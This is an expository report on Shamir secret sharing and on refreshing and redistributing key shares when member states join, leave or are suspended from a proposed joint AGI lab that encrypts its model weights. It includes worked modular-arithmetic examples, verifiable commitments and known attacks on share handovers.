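# Resharing cryptographic keys when states join, leave or are suspended from a joint AI lab

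## Why a joint AI lab would split its key among member states

A group can divide a cryptographic key into pieces, called shares, so that each member holds one and recovering the key takes some minimum number of them. Resharing means giving out new shares of the same key, either to the same group or to one whose membership has changed. This matters for AI policy because at least one detailed plan for an international AI laboratory would have governments jointly lock the finished model with a key that no single government holds. When governments join such a lab, leave it or fall out with each other, somebody has to work out who should hold shares.

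### The Forethought proposal

The plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note about a coalition of mostly democratic states building AGI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites, and its working name is "Intelsat for AGI".

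Nine countries would found the organisation. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Votes would be proportional to equity. Other countries and large companies could buy in later.

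The other eight have an obvious reason to worry that the United States might take full control of the project's data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), distributing parts to each founding member, and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agree. In a footnote, it suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, or something similar.

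In this report's running example, nine states each hold one share of the key, and recovering it takes two-thirds of the shares. Any six shares are therefore enough, while any five reveal nothing about the key. Cryptographers call this a threshold of 6 of 9, or in general k of n.

The numbers have some political consequences, by this report's own arithmetic. The United States needs five partners to open the weights. The Five Eyes countries acting together are one share short. The four chip-supply states can together block any decryption, because only five shares remain without them. Six of the eight other founders could open the weights without the United States.

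That last possibility does not fit the voting rules. Releasing a model's weights is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes, but the members other than the United States together hold at most 48%. (The body of the note also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders; the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition.) Six founders could therefore have the cryptographic means to release the weights without the legal right to do so. Conversely, four founders can block a release that has passed the vote by declining to supply their shares.

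The draft treaty has very few rules on changes of membership. It names the founders and invites others to join. Its list of major decisions includes whether to exclude a willing applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to amend and enforce the treaty. The arrangement is interim, with a definitive one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft has no clause on withdrawal, suspension, encryption, key shares or their replacement; the divided key appears only in the body of the note. It has no rule for what happens to a suspended member's share, even if "enforcement" could perhaps be read to cover suspension.

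Under the proposal, only founders hold key shares, so China or the European Union could join the lab, buy equity and take a seat without receiving a key share. The list of holders changes when a founder leaves or when the members decide to give a newcomer a key share.

### What the states would be holding

Training an AI model means finding good values for a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, or train it further for purposes its makers ruled out. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, and nobody can be confident of recovering a stolen copy. Encryption turns the weights into ciphertext, a scrambled copy that is useless without the key. The lab can then store the ciphertext in several countries and focus on protecting the key, which for a modern cipher is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long.

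Forethought's wording doesn't make clear whether the "parts" are parts of the weights or of the key. Shamir's method works on any number, so in principle the states could share the weights directly, but each share would be as large as the weights themselves. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, nine shares would total 18 terabytes, while nine shares of the key would total about 288 bytes (own arithmetic). Sharing the key is the sensible reading, and it also makes resharing manageable, since states can replace 32-byte shares far more easily than 2-terabyte ones.

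Shamir (1979) explained in *How to Share a Secret* what is wrong with arrangements simpler than a threshold. A key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost through a single accident or act of sabotage. Copies in several places give a thief or a traitor several chances to get the key. If every member must take part, each has a veto, which can paralyse the group, and one lost share would make the ciphertext permanently unreadable. Shamir had company executives in mind, but a treaty organisation fits his description fairly well, as a setting in which "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate".

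Shamir began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. The nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each (own arithmetic). Every possible group of five states would have its own lock, and the four states outside that group would hold the keys to it. Shamir's scheme replaces the locks and keys with one number per person.

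### Shamir's scheme

The scheme relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1, so two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. With fewer than k points, infinitely many polynomials of that degree fit.

For a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five. Whoever sets up the scheme, usually called the dealer, first picks a prime number p larger than both the key s and the number of states. All arithmetic is then done modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The dealer picks five random numbers a₁ to a₅ between 0 and p−1, each value equally likely, and forms

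q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (mod p).

The key is the constant term, so q(0) = s. State number 1 receives q(1), state number 2 receives q(2), and so on up to q(9). Nobody receives q(0), and the dealer then destroys the polynomial.

Six states can recover the key from their shares by Lagrange interpolation, the standard formula for the curve through a given set of points. They do not need the whole curve, only its value at zero. If S is the set of states taking part, then

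s = Σ λᵢ · q(i), summed over every i in S, where λᵢ = Π j / (j − i), multiplied over every other j in S (mod p).

The multipliers λᵢ depend only on which states take part. They are public and contain nothing secret. If states 1 to 6 take part, the formula becomes (own arithmetic)

s = 6q(1) − 15q(2) + 20q(3) − 15q(4) + 6q(5) − q(6) (mod p).

Another six states would use other multipliers and get the same key.

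The same equation shows why five shares reveal nothing about the key. If states 1 to 5 pool their shares, they can calculate every term except the last, so they know only that the key equals a known number minus q(6). But q(6) could be any whole number from 0 to p−1, and each value gives a different key, so the five shares don't rule out any key.

Shamir made the general argument with polynomials. For every candidate key, exactly one polynomial of degree k−1 passes through the k−1 known points and has that key as its constant term. The dealer chose the coefficients uniformly at random, so all p of these polynomials are equally likely. The five states therefore have no reason to prefer one key to another, however much computing power they have. They would still have the ciphertext and could try to break the cipher itself, but their shares would give them no advantage over an outsider who had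 stolen the same file.

Computing the shares modulo a large prime prevents a leak that would occur with ordinary whole numbers. With whole numbers and a threshold of two, the second share would be s + 2a₁, which is odd exactly when the key s is odd, so a single share would reveal one bit of the key.

Shamir also noted that a group can give some members more weight by giving them several key shares. In his example, a company president gets three, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. If a joint lab allocated key shares by investment, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold and open the model weights alone, because it would own 52 of the nine founders' 67 percentage points of equity, or about 78% (own arithmetic). Forethought's safeguard works only because it counts each founder once.

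The basic scheme has two weaknesses that become serious when the participants are states. The dealer knows the key and every share when handing out the shares. A state can also spoil the result by handing in a wrong number, and the others cannot tell from the formula which state did it. Many of the steps in later protocols for renewing and transferring shares address these two problems.

### Assembling the key, or never assembling it

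One way for six states to use their shares is to send them to a single machine, which computes s, decrypts the weights and then erases s. Shamir's own example is a cheque-signing device that accepts any three executives' magnetic cards, generates a temporary copy of the signature key and later destroys it. Such a device holds the whole key during use, so Shamir's point that it contains no secrets and needs no protection against inspection applies only between uses. In a joint lab, the machine may stand on the territory of the state that the others want to restrain. If someone copies the key while the machine holds it, the threshold no longer protects anything encrypted with that key.

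Threshold decryption avoids this. Each state uses its share on its own premises and sends out only a partial result, and the partial results combine into the decrypted message without anyone computing s. ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, shows how. It works in a mathematical group with p elements, all of them powers of one element g. The lab publishes h = gˢ, with which anyone can lock a message that only s can unlock. To protect a model, the lab takes these steps:

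1. It picks a fresh file key K and encrypts the weights under K with an ordinary fast cipher.
2. It picks a random number r, stores the pair A = gʳ and B = K · hʳ next to the ciphertext, and then destroys r and its own copy of K.
3. When six states agree to open the model, each raises A to the power of its own share and sends back the result, A^q(i).
4. A machine raises each answer to the power λᵢ and multiplies the six together. Exponents add up under multiplication, so the Lagrange formula gives A^s, which equals hʳ.
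5. The machine divides B by hʳ and obtains K.

The key s is never in one place during this process. It need not be in one place at the start either, because the states can use a protocol that generates it jointly, without a dealer.

The machine ends up with K and then the decrypted weights, so a state that controls the machine can still copy this one model. The other models stay locked because each has its own file key, and the states can consent to opening one without opening the rest. If the machine assembled s, the states would have to trust that it had really erased s to be sure the other models stayed locked.

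This difference matters for resharing because new shares of an old key are useful only if the key is still secret. Once a machine has assembled the key, the states must trust in every later resharing that nobody kept a copy. States that have only ever used threshold decryption can in principle keep the same key through many changes of membership. Forethought's proposal is compatible with either method, but a lab that expected its membership to change would have good reason to prefer threshold decryption.

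Shamir wrote that a group can replace its shares without changing the key by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term. He recommended doing this often, because shares that leak at different times cannot then be used together unless they come from the same "edition" of the polynomial. The period between renewals is now called an epoch. Applying the Lagrange formula to five shares from this epoch and one from the last gives a meaningless number, because the shares lie on different curves. However, six shares kept from a single earlier epoch would still recover the key.

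### Other proposals for a joint lab

Most plans for an international AI lab do not discuss keys. The label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, covers everything from an institute that tests models to a project that builds them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that label.

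The proposal closest to Forethought's in ambition is probably *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written for "bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It discusses pooling computing, talent and data at length but has no provision on who keeps the weights. An endnote leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally with access for members, release them openly or combine these. The choice matters for key-splitting because a shared key would protect little if each member received a working copy under licence, whereas central deployment raises the problem that Forethought wants to solve.

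Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, also do not discuss custody of the weights. Their lab would train one base model, make an American and a Chinese version of it, and divide the computing power for running them roughly equally. The plan is meant to give both countries the model at the same time, so locking either one out would work against that aim. A threshold scheme also has little to offer two parties. If one share is enough, each side in effect has its own copy of the key, and if both are needed, each side can veto the other's use.

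The "Airbus for AI" would have no key to split, because it would publish its model weights. Public AI (2025) presents it as an international public-private frontier lab on open infrastructure, and an article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes its product as a family of open-source base models that anyone may use free of charge.

The plans from CFG, a European think tank, fall somewhere in between. *Building CERN for AI* would leave ultimate control with the member countries and use tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology, and *CERN for AI* asks for openness where responsible and security where necessary. A divided key could serve these principles, but so could a guarded vault.

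Interest in joint control has grown for reasons unrelated to cryptography. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) bases its case for a multinational partnership on an episode in June 2026, when European organisations gained and then lost access to an American model with frontier cybersecurity capability. A state that depends on someone else's permission can lose access overnight. A share of a key gives its holder a part in the decision, but does not let the holder use the model alone. Before signing, a state would want to know whether the other holders could use resharing to make its share useless without its consent.

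No joint AI lab with a key split among member states exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland back it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of states would own a non-profit company that hires the researchers and chooses the projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The founders mention both open science and spin-off companies, but Libnanews points out that their communiqué does not specify how models or their parameters will be licensed. It is therefore too early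 to say whether EFAI will have secret weights. Its consortium is to be open to more states, so if it ever divides a key, the list of holders may well change.

If one of the nine founders in the example leaves, two-thirds of eight rounds up to six, so the threshold stays at six with only eight holders. If a tenth state joins as a holder, two-thirds of ten rounds up to seven (own arithmetic). But the existing shares are points on a polynomial of degree five, so any six of them will still recover the key, even if the treaty now requires seven. A departing state's share also remains valid. Shamir remarked that a share is deleted only when the person leaving makes it inaccessible "even to himself", which a government can more easily promise than prove. The lab therefore has to decide what happens to the nine shares when its membership changes.

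## Giving the same holders new shares without changing the key

If nine governments keep the same key shares for twenty years, a hostile intelligence service has twenty years to steal six of them. It could break into one country's key office, copy the share, and try another country a few years later. Each government might find the intruder and clean its machines, but the stolen shares would still lie on the same polynomial, so any six could still be combined to recover the key. Shamir proposed replacing the shares often. Replacing them while keeping the same holders and key is called a refresh.

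### The mobile attacker

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), which was motivated by computer viruses, gave the first mathematical account of an attacker who moves around in this way. In its model, the attacker has a fixed number of pebbles and places them on any machines it likes at the start of every round. It reads the whole memory of each machine with a pebble on it and decides what that machine does. When the attacker moves a pebble elsewhere, the machine it was on restarts with clean software and fresh random numbers. The attacker may control every machine at some point, but never more machines at once than it has pebbles.

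Cryptographers now call this a mobile attacker. In the nine-state example, it may compromise any five states in one epoch and a different five in the next, but never six in the same epoch.

Ostrovsky and Yung also showed how the holders can renew the shares themselves, by adding a random polynomial with a constant term of zero to the one that holds the secret. They used general-purpose methods for joint computation, and Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, calls the result infeasible in practice because those methods are so inefficient. In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, replaced them with a short protocol designed for this task. In their example, a secret must last five years, and refreshing the shares weekly cuts the time an attacker has to break into enough places from five years to one week.

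### The refresh protocol

The nine states begin with shares q(1) to q(9) of the key s, on a polynomial of degree five. At the start of each new epoch they take these steps:

1. Each state j picks five random numbers b₁ to b₅ and forms δⱼ(x) = b₁x + b₂x² + b₃x³ + b₄x⁴ + b₅x⁵ (mod p). This polynomial has no constant term, so δⱼ(0) = 0.
2. State j secretly sends every other state i the number δⱼ(i), and keeps δⱼ(j) for itself.
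3. Each state i adds the nine numbers it now has to its share. Its new share is q(i) + δ₁(i) + δ₂(i) + … + δ₉(i) (mod p).
4. Each state deletes its old share, its own polynomial and all the numbers it received, and keeps only the new share.

The new shares lie on the polynomial q(x) + δ₁(x) + … + δ₉(x). Each δ polynomial is zero at x = 0, so the sum there is still s and the key does not change. Nobody computes s at any stage, and no dealer takes part. The states exchange 72 private numbers in all (own arithmetic) and do not change the encrypted weights.

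All nine states contribute because whoever knows the whole sum can convert any old share into a new one. If one state chose the refresh polynomial alone, the others would have to trust it to forget the polynomial. With nine contributions, the sum is random as long as at least one state picks its numbers at random and keeps them secret.

### A worked example

A smaller example has five holders, a threshold of three and a key of 7, with all numbers modulo 31. The polynomial 7 + 5x + 2x² gives the old shares below. Suppose the holders pick the polynomials 3x + 8x², 12x + 3x², 20x + 17x², 8x + 30x² and 25x + 5x². The x coefficients add up to 68 and the x² coefficients to 63, which are 6 and 1 modulo 31, so the refresh polynomial is 6x + x² (own arithmetic throughout the example).

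| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| 4 | 28 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 13 |

Holder 1, for instance, has 11 from its own polynomial and receives 15, 6, 7 and 30 from the others. The five values add up to 69, which is 7 modulo 31.

When holders 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares, the Lagrange multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

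- With three new shares they get 3·21 − 3·10 + 5 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31. This is the key.
- With new shares from holders 1 and 2 and the old share from holder 3 they get 3·21 − 3·10 + 9 = 42, which is 11. This is wrong.
- With three old shares they get 3·14 − 3·25 + 9 = −24, which is 7 again.

The mixed result differs from the key by 27, the amount that holder 3 added in the refresh. An attacker who doesn't know this amount cannot correct the error, and since it could be anything from 0 to 30, the result of 11 gives no information about the key. The last calculation confirms that a full set of old shares still gives the key after a refresh.

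Suppose an attacker copies five of the nine states' old shares before the refresh and five new shares after it, perhaps from different states. For every key the attacker might guess, exactly one old polynomial fits the old shares and exactly one new polynomial fits the new shares. The difference between these two polynomials has a constant term of zero, so the states could have picked it as their refresh polynomial, and they were as likely to pick it as any other. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the key from the ten shares.

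An attacker who is present during the refresh is more dangerous, because it sees both the old and the new share of every state it controls. Five such pairs are enough to determine the refresh polynomial, because the polynomial is known to be zero at x = 0. The attacker could then convert a sixth state's old share into its new one. Herzberg and colleagues deal with this by counting a holder compromised during a refresh as compromised in both the epochs before and after it. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) point out in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* that an attacker that compromises the maximum permitted number of holders during a refresh may then compromise no others in either epoch.

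### Commitments and accusations

The procedure so far assumes that every state follows the rules. A state trying to wreck the key could send a false point, which would leave the recipient with a useless share. It could also use a polynomial with a constant term of, say, 2 instead of 0. All the new shares would then agree with one another, but the key they recovered would be s + 2, which would not decrypt the weights.

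Commitments expose both tricks. Herzberg and colleagues use a method that Feldman published in 1987. It needs a public number g whose powers repeat every p steps, in a group where nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. Each state j publishes C₁ = g^b₁, C₂ = g^b₂ and so on up to C₅, one for each coefficient of its polynomial. State i, having received the number u, then checks that

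gᵘ = C₁^i · C₂^(i²) · C₃^(i³) · C₄^(i⁴) · C₅^(i⁵).

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to δⱼ(i), and the check succeeds only if u is the correct point. In Feldman's original version, the dealer also publishes a commitment to the constant term. Herzberg and colleagues leave that commitment out, so the published values can only describe a polynomial whose constant term is zero.

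In the small example, g can be 13 with multiplication modulo 311, because the powers of 13 then repeat every 31 steps. Holder 2 chose 12x + 3x² and publishes 13¹² = 146 and 13³ = 20. It sends holder 3 the number 12·3 + 3·9 = 63, which is 1 modulo 31. Holder 3 computes 13¹ = 13 on the left and 146³ · 20⁹ = 270 · 250 on the right, which is also 13 modulo 311, and accepts. If holder 2 had secretly added a constant term of 2, it would have sent 3, and holder 3 would have found 13³ = 20 on the left and 13 on the right (own arithmetic). With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponents by trying all 31, so a real system uses numbers far too large to search.

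Because the states broadcast their commitments and encrypted points, everyone can see a missing message, a wrong date or two contradictory signed messages. Only the recipient can see that a point fails the check, so it has to broadcast an accusation, which may be false. The accused state answers by publishing the disputed point and the random numbers it used to encrypt it. Everyone can repeat the encryption, compare the result with the earlier broadcast and run the check. If the encryption matches and the point passes, the accuser is the cheat. The states leave any cheat's polynomial out of the sum and continue with the rest. The procedure depends on messages arriving on time, and Schultz describes a weakness in the accusation step on networks where they may not.

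Feldman's commitments make gˢ public. Nobody can feasibly compute the whole key s from gˢ, but Herzberg and colleagues note that it leaks partial information about s. A lab that uses ElGamal threshold decryption reveals nothing more this way, because it has already published gˢ as its encryption key. Other users can switch to a variant by Pedersen that hides the key perfectly.

A large quantum computer could compute s from gˢ. Two preprints apply the same refresh to cryptography designed to withstand such computers. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, use it for a group of servers that jointly compute a keyed function without seeing the client's input. The servers update the commitments along with the shares but leave the commitment to the constant term unchanged. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the refresh to shares of a signature key. Both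 follow the 1991 rule that each holder adds shares of zero to its existing share.

### Restoring a lost or damaged share

A state can lose its share in a fire or a disk failure, and an intruder can alter a share without being noticed. With a threshold of six, the key is lost once four states have lost their shares (own arithmetic), so the other states need a way to replace a share before that happens.

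To find damaged shares, every state keeps a list of commitments to all nine current shares, the values g^q(1) to g^q(9), and updates it at each refresh. Before the next refresh, the states broadcast their lists and take the majority version as correct. If a state's entry for its own share differs from the majority version, that state needs a replacement share.

If six states sent their shares to a state that was missing its own, it could compute the missing share, but it could also compute the key. The helpers therefore disguise their shares first. Suppose holder 4 in the small example has lost its new share, 6. Each helper picks a random polynomial and sends the other helpers their points on it, much as in a refresh, except that the polynomial is zero at x = 4 rather than at x = 0. Suppose these polynomials add up to 26 + 5x + x². Modulo 31, this sum is 1, 9 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Holders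 1, 2 and 3 add these values to their shares and send holder 4 the results, 22, 19 and 24. Interpolating at x = 4 uses the multipliers 1, −3 and 3, so holder 4 gets 22 − 57 + 72 = 37, which is 6 modulo 31. If it tries to compute the key from the same three numbers, it gets 2 instead of 7 (own arithmetic).

The disguise is zero only at holder 4's position, so holder 4 recovers its share and learns nothing else. The helpers use the disguised values only for this repair and keep their real shares.

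An intruder may also have copied the private key a state uses to read messages from the other states, and could use it to read the next round of refresh messages. Each update therefore begins with every state creating a new pair of communication keys and signing the new public key with its old private key. An intruder who still has the old key can sign a false replacement, but then there are two conflicting announcements signed with the same key, and everyone knows that the state has been broken into. The update then moves on to restoration and ends with the refresh.

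### What the theorem promises

The main theorem of Herzberg and colleagues covers this whole sequence. In terms of a threshold of k of n, it makes two promises about an attacker that compromises at most k−1 holders in each epoch. The attacker's chance of working out anything about the key, beyond what is already public, rises by no more than a negligible amount. And any k honest holders can recover the key in any epoch. The promises depend on several conditions:

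- k−1 is less than half of n.
- The attacker has limited computing power and cannot break the encryption, the signatures or the commitments.
- The holders share a clock and a broadcast channel that reaches all of them, and nobody can block an honest holder's messages.
- Somebody set up the original shares correctly, and holders can restart a compromised machine with clean software once they detect the intrusion.
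- Honest holders delete their old shares and everything else they used in the refresh.

The 1995 conference paper omits the proofs. Nikov and colleagues restate the protocol and the half-of-n condition. The attacks they describe are on later variants designed to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power.

The half-of-n condition rules out the joint lab's six-of-nine threshold, because k−1 is five, which is more than half of nine. The largest threshold the theorem allows for nine holders is five (own arithmetic). Six is too high because, if five states turn against the scheme, the four honest ones left cannot recover a key that needs six shares.

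Secrecy fails at a different point. The counting argument for ten stolen shares works for six of nine if all states follow the protocol. Nikov and colleagues give a more precise condition for a related method, in which holders split and distribute their own shares. The number of holders whose secrets the attacker can read, plus the number of those it can make misbehave, must be smaller than n. For six of nine, this allows five states to leak their shares and up to three of those five to cheat as well (own arithmetic). That seems a reasonable fit for the lab, where four states can block decryption anyway. If the founders feared open sabotage by more than three states, they could lower the threshold to five, but five states could then open the weights. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) and *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest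 Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) also present schemes for groups with a corrupt majority.

Governments will find deletion the hardest condition to accept on trust. Suppose an attacker copies five shares in one epoch and breaks into a sixth state in the next, staying within its limit both times. If the sixth state failed to delete its old share, the attacker now has six shares from the same epoch and can reconstruct the key. Ostrovsky and Yung wrote that protection against a mobile attacker is impossible unless machines can erase part of their memory. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, confirm this for ordinary computers and propose a way around it that needs quantum computers. A lab built with today's hardware has to rely on deletion, and nothing in the 1995 protocol lets one state check that another has deleted its old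 share.

### What refresh cannot do

A refresh does not change the threshold, because the 1995 protocol has every holder use a polynomial of the same degree as the existing one. Using polynomials of a lower degree would not lower the threshold, because the highest coefficient of the old polynomial would remain.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58359* (2025), the documentation for ZF FROST, a software library for threshold signatures, had not made clear that the library's refresh function cannot change the threshold. Users who entered a smaller threshold could still sign, but only with the original number of shares, and the attempt may have weakened their shares. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58359* (2025) lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 as affected. The maintainers had not worked out the exact consequences. One likely problem is that a shorter refresh polynomial has fewer random coefficients, so a smaller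 group of holders who know both their old and new shares can reconstruct it.

A refresh also can't admit a new state, because it only provides numbers to add to existing shares, and a tenth state wouldn't have one. The existing states could adapt the restoration procedure to compute a share, q(10), for the new state, but the threshold would stay at six.

Leaving a state out is easier. If eight states refresh their shares and send nothing to the ninth, its share stays on the old polynomial and no longer works with theirs. But Herzberg and colleagues assume that the list of holders is fixed and that a compromised holder will recover, and their procedure repairs the share of a holder that missed a refresh. *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups* points out that refreshing does not protect against a permanently compromised server, such as one with compromised firmware,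 and that the group must be able to remove it. A government that has turned against the lab poses much the same problem, since its partners cannot make it trustworthy again by reinstalling software. Sharma and Srivastava use a separate procedure to pass the key to a new group, possibly with a different threshold, by having the old holders split their shares among the new ones.

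## Handing the key to a changed list of members

A handover moves the same key from an old list of holders to a new one, possibly with a new threshold. In *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, Desmedt and Jajodia (1997) showed how to do this without anyone computing the key, and called the method redistribution. One of their examples is an organisation that decides by majority and keeps admitting members, such as the United Nations. In another, an enemy has permanently taken over two holders and is close to taking two more. The other holders can shut out the first two with a refresh, but they may also want a different threshold before the enemy gets further.

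### Splitting the old shares

Suppose a tenth state joins the nine and the treaty raises the threshold from six to seven. Any six of the old states can carry out the handover:

1. The six states announce that they are taking part, which fixes their Lagrange multipliers λᵢ. Each state i multiplies its share by λᵢ. By the Lagrange formula, the six weighted shares add up to the key.
2. Each of the six picks a random polynomial fᵢ of degree six, with its weighted share as the constant term.
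3. State i privately sends the number fᵢ(j) to each state j on the new list.
4. Each state on the new list adds up the six numbers it now has. The sum is its new share.
5. All nine old states delete their old shares, and the six delete their polynomials and the numbers they sent.

The new shares lie on the sum of the six polynomials. The constant term of that sum is the sum of the weighted shares, which is the key. Its degree is six, so recovering the key takes seven new shares. If all six states stay on the list, they send 54 private numbers in total (own arithmetic).

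The old states can choose both n and the threshold k for the new arrangement. The number of recipients sets n, and the degree of the polynomials sets k. To lower the threshold to five, they would use polynomials of degree four. Redistribution can lower the threshold, unlike a refresh, because it carries over only the constant term of the old polynomial.

In Desmedt and Jajodia's scheme, the old holders split their shares unweighted, and the new holders multiply each number they receive by the sender's λᵢ before adding. The new shares are equally valid, and the new holders can wait to see whose numbers arrive before choosing six senders, provided they all choose the same six.

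The type of key also affects the size of the shares. With ElGamal, shares stay the same size however often the list changes. With RSA, another common public-key method, the holders cannot reduce their numbers by the appropriate modulus because knowing it would give them the private key. They must use ordinary whole numbers and hide them behind much larger random ones, and Desmedt and Jajodia note that the shares grow with every redistribution.

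### A worked example

The small example has a threshold of three, a key of 7 and arithmetic modulo 31. Before any refresh, states 1 to 5 hold the shares 14, 25, 9, 28 and 20. State 3 then leaves, state 6 joins, and the threshold stays at three. States 1, 2 and 4 carry out the handover. The arithmetic throughout the example is this report's own.

States 1, 2 and 4 multiply their shares of 14, 25 and 28 by 13, −2 and 21. Modulo 31, this gives weighted shares of 27, 12 and 30, which add up to 69, or 7 modulo 31. State 1 then picks the polynomial 27 + 2x + x², state 2 picks 12 + 5x + 3x², and state 4 picks 30 + 4x + 2x².

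| New holder | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 4 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| 6 | 13 | 26 | 2 | 10 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 11x + 6x², though no state ever sees this polynomial. Combining shares gives the following results:

- New shares 1, 2 and 4 give 13·24 − 2·22 + 21·23 = 751, which is 7 modulo 31. This is the key.
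- New shares 1 and 2 with state 3's old share give 3·24 − 3·22 + 9 = 15, which is wrong.

State 3 neither helped with the handover nor received anything from it. Its old share still works with two other old shares, as it would after a refresh.

### Proving that a state split its real share

A state could sabotage the key by sending inconsistent numbers, but Feldman's commitments reveal this, as they do in a refresh. Each old state publishes commitments to the coefficients of its polynomial, this time including the constant term, and each new holder checks the number it received against them.

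This check proves only that the state split some number correctly. Suppose state 2 splits 13 instead of its weighted share, 12. Every number it sends passes the check, and all the new shares are consistent with one another, but they recover the wrong key, 8. If the old states have deleted their shares by the time anyone notices, the weights could be lost permanently.

*Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) identifies this gap in Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol, and a similar one in an RSA scheme by Frankel and colleagues. Its protocol closes the gap with one more check, in which the new holders multiply the old states' commitments to their constant terms. Those terms are the weighted shares, which add up to s, so the product should be gˢ, the public commitment to the key.

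In the small example, with g = 13 and multiplication modulo 311, the commitments to 27, 12 and 30 are 250, 146 and 24. Their product is 224 modulo 311, which equals 13⁷, as it should. If state 2 splits 13 instead of 12, its commitment is 32 and the product is 113 rather than 224, so the new holders reject the handover (own arithmetic).

The new holders need the right value of gˢ for this. In the 2002 protocol, the old holders keep it from the original set-up and pass it on. A newcomer cannot simply trust the value that most of them send, because most of the old holders carrying out the handover may be lying. If a joint lab uses ElGamal, however, gˢ is its public encryption key, so a newcomer can look it up before joining.

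To find out which state caused a wrong product, the new holders need a commitment to each old share. The 1995 refresh protocol already has every state keep a list of these commitments to find damaged shares. If the lab publishes the list in each epoch, anyone can check state i by raising its entry to the power λᵢ and comparing the result with the commitment to the constant term of its polynomial. State 2's entry would give 146, so the check would expose state 2 if it published 32 (own arithmetic).

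Wong and colleagues assume that at least k old holders are honest, that at most k−1 are not, and that all the new holders are honest. For nine states, the assumptions about the old holders limit the threshold k to at most five (own arithmetic), the same limit as in the 1995 refresh theorem. The assumption about new holders is harder to justify for a lab of governments, because a state could join to obstruct or spy on the others.

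### An attacker on both lists

During a handover, the old and new holders are all active, and an attacker may control members of both lists. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) allows for an attacker who controls up to k−1 members of each list, or 2(k−1) in all. The 1995 theorem for refreshes doesn't cover this attacker.

This could happen in the joint lab without any hacking. Suppose state 9 leaves, state 10 joins, and states 1 to 4 secretly cooperate with both of them. The old and new member lists then each contain five conspirators, one short of the threshold of six, but together they contain six.

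States 1 to 4 and 9 can recover the key with state 10's help if the lab admits state 10 in the simplest way, by computing another point on the current polynomial for it. The five states already have five points, and state 10 brings the sixth they need. In the small example, states 1 and 2 hold 14 and 25, and state 6 would receive 16. With the multipliers for these three states, 21·14 + 14·25 + 28·16 is 7 modulo 31, which is the key (own arithmetic).

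Passing a departing member's share to its replacement has the same weakness. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* describes five holders with a threshold of three, two of whom leave and hand their shares to two newcomers. An attacker controls one holder who stays and one who leaves before the handover, and both newcomers after it. The attacker already has one of the newcomers' shares, but the other is new. It now has three shares and therefore the key, even though it never controlled more than two members of either list at once.

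The 1995 refresh also fails against this attacker. Maram and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Nikov and Nikova for an attack that breaks the refresh when k−1 holders in the old group and k−1 in the new group are corrupt. An attacker inside five states during a refresh already has five new shares when the new epoch begins, so it needs only one more to recover the key. In the refresh example, an attacker inside holders 1 and 2 sees their new shares, 21 and 10. If it later reads holder 3's new share, 5, it can compute the key as 3·21 − 3·10 + 5 = 38 (own arithmetic).

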